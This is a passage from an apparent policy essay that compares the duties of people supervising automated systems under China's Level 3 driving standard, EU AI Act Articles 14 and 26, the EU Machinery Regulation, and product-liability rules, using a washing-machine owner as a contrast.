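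China has concentrated on what the car must do. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, published in August 2026, is due to take effect on July 1, 2027. A Level 3 car will have to monitor whether the driver can take over, as 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. The system must also be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits and the user's changing role, and testers will check their safety procedures and records as well as the car.

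Monitoring the driver is useful if the car uses the information to warn her earlier or to stop, but it doesn't show her what is happening on the road. The standard also leaves liability to other laws. Under a 2022 Shenzhen regulation, for example, the driver of an automated car is liable for an accident that is the car's fault, and can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused it. Under such a rule, a recording of an inattentive driver could help the manufacturer as easily as it helps her.

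### What designers owe the supervisor in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that design "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

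These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. Cars have separate approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

The Act covers information and means fairly well but barely covers time. A recruiter who has to review 200 computer-generated rejections in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She may have the training and authority to overrule any of them but not enough time to read the applications. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but a clear limit on workload would protect her better.

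Warning people about over-reliance is also a weak safeguard, as Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's experiment with students showed. For some systems that identify people by their faces, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately. This will help if they make different mistakes, but the same blurred photograph may mislead both. Green's proposal would partly address these weaknesses by requiring an agency to have evidence that its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them.

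The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors, which must keep its essential safety functions working without constant attention from an operator. Where relevant, the machine needs a "supervisory function" that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movement and work area. This function must alert the supervisor to present or imminent dangers that require intervention. The supervisor can stop or restart the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run if the supervisory function is off.

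This regulation comes closest to matching a supervisor's duties to what she can do. The machine handles routine safety, and she has a small set of commands whose effects she can see. But the regulation sets no minimum time between an alert and the harm, and no limit on how many tractors one person may supervise. An employer could therefore give her an excellent view of each tractor but assign her more tractors than she can monitor.

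### The owner of a washing machine

A washing machine's owner has no license or training. Her duties, such as connecting the hoses properly, cleaning the filter and not overloading the drum, come mostly from the manual. Product-safety law puts most of the burden on the manufacturer, who has to make the machine safe for normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A warning in the manual doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the manufacturer could have fixed.

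New EU rules on product liability apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and explicitly cover software. An injured owner has to prove that the machine was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may reduce her compensation if she contributed to the damage. She may also owe her downstairs neighbors money if she keeps using a machine with a leaking hose and floods their apartment.

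The law can fairly expect more of an owner once she learns of a danger. When Whirlpool recalled its washing machines over a faulty door lock, it told owners to unplug them, or at least to wash at no more than 20 degrees to keep the heating element off. An owner who received that notice knew of the danger and had plenty of time and an easy way to act on it. Someone who had bought the same machine secondhand might never have heard from Whirlpool.
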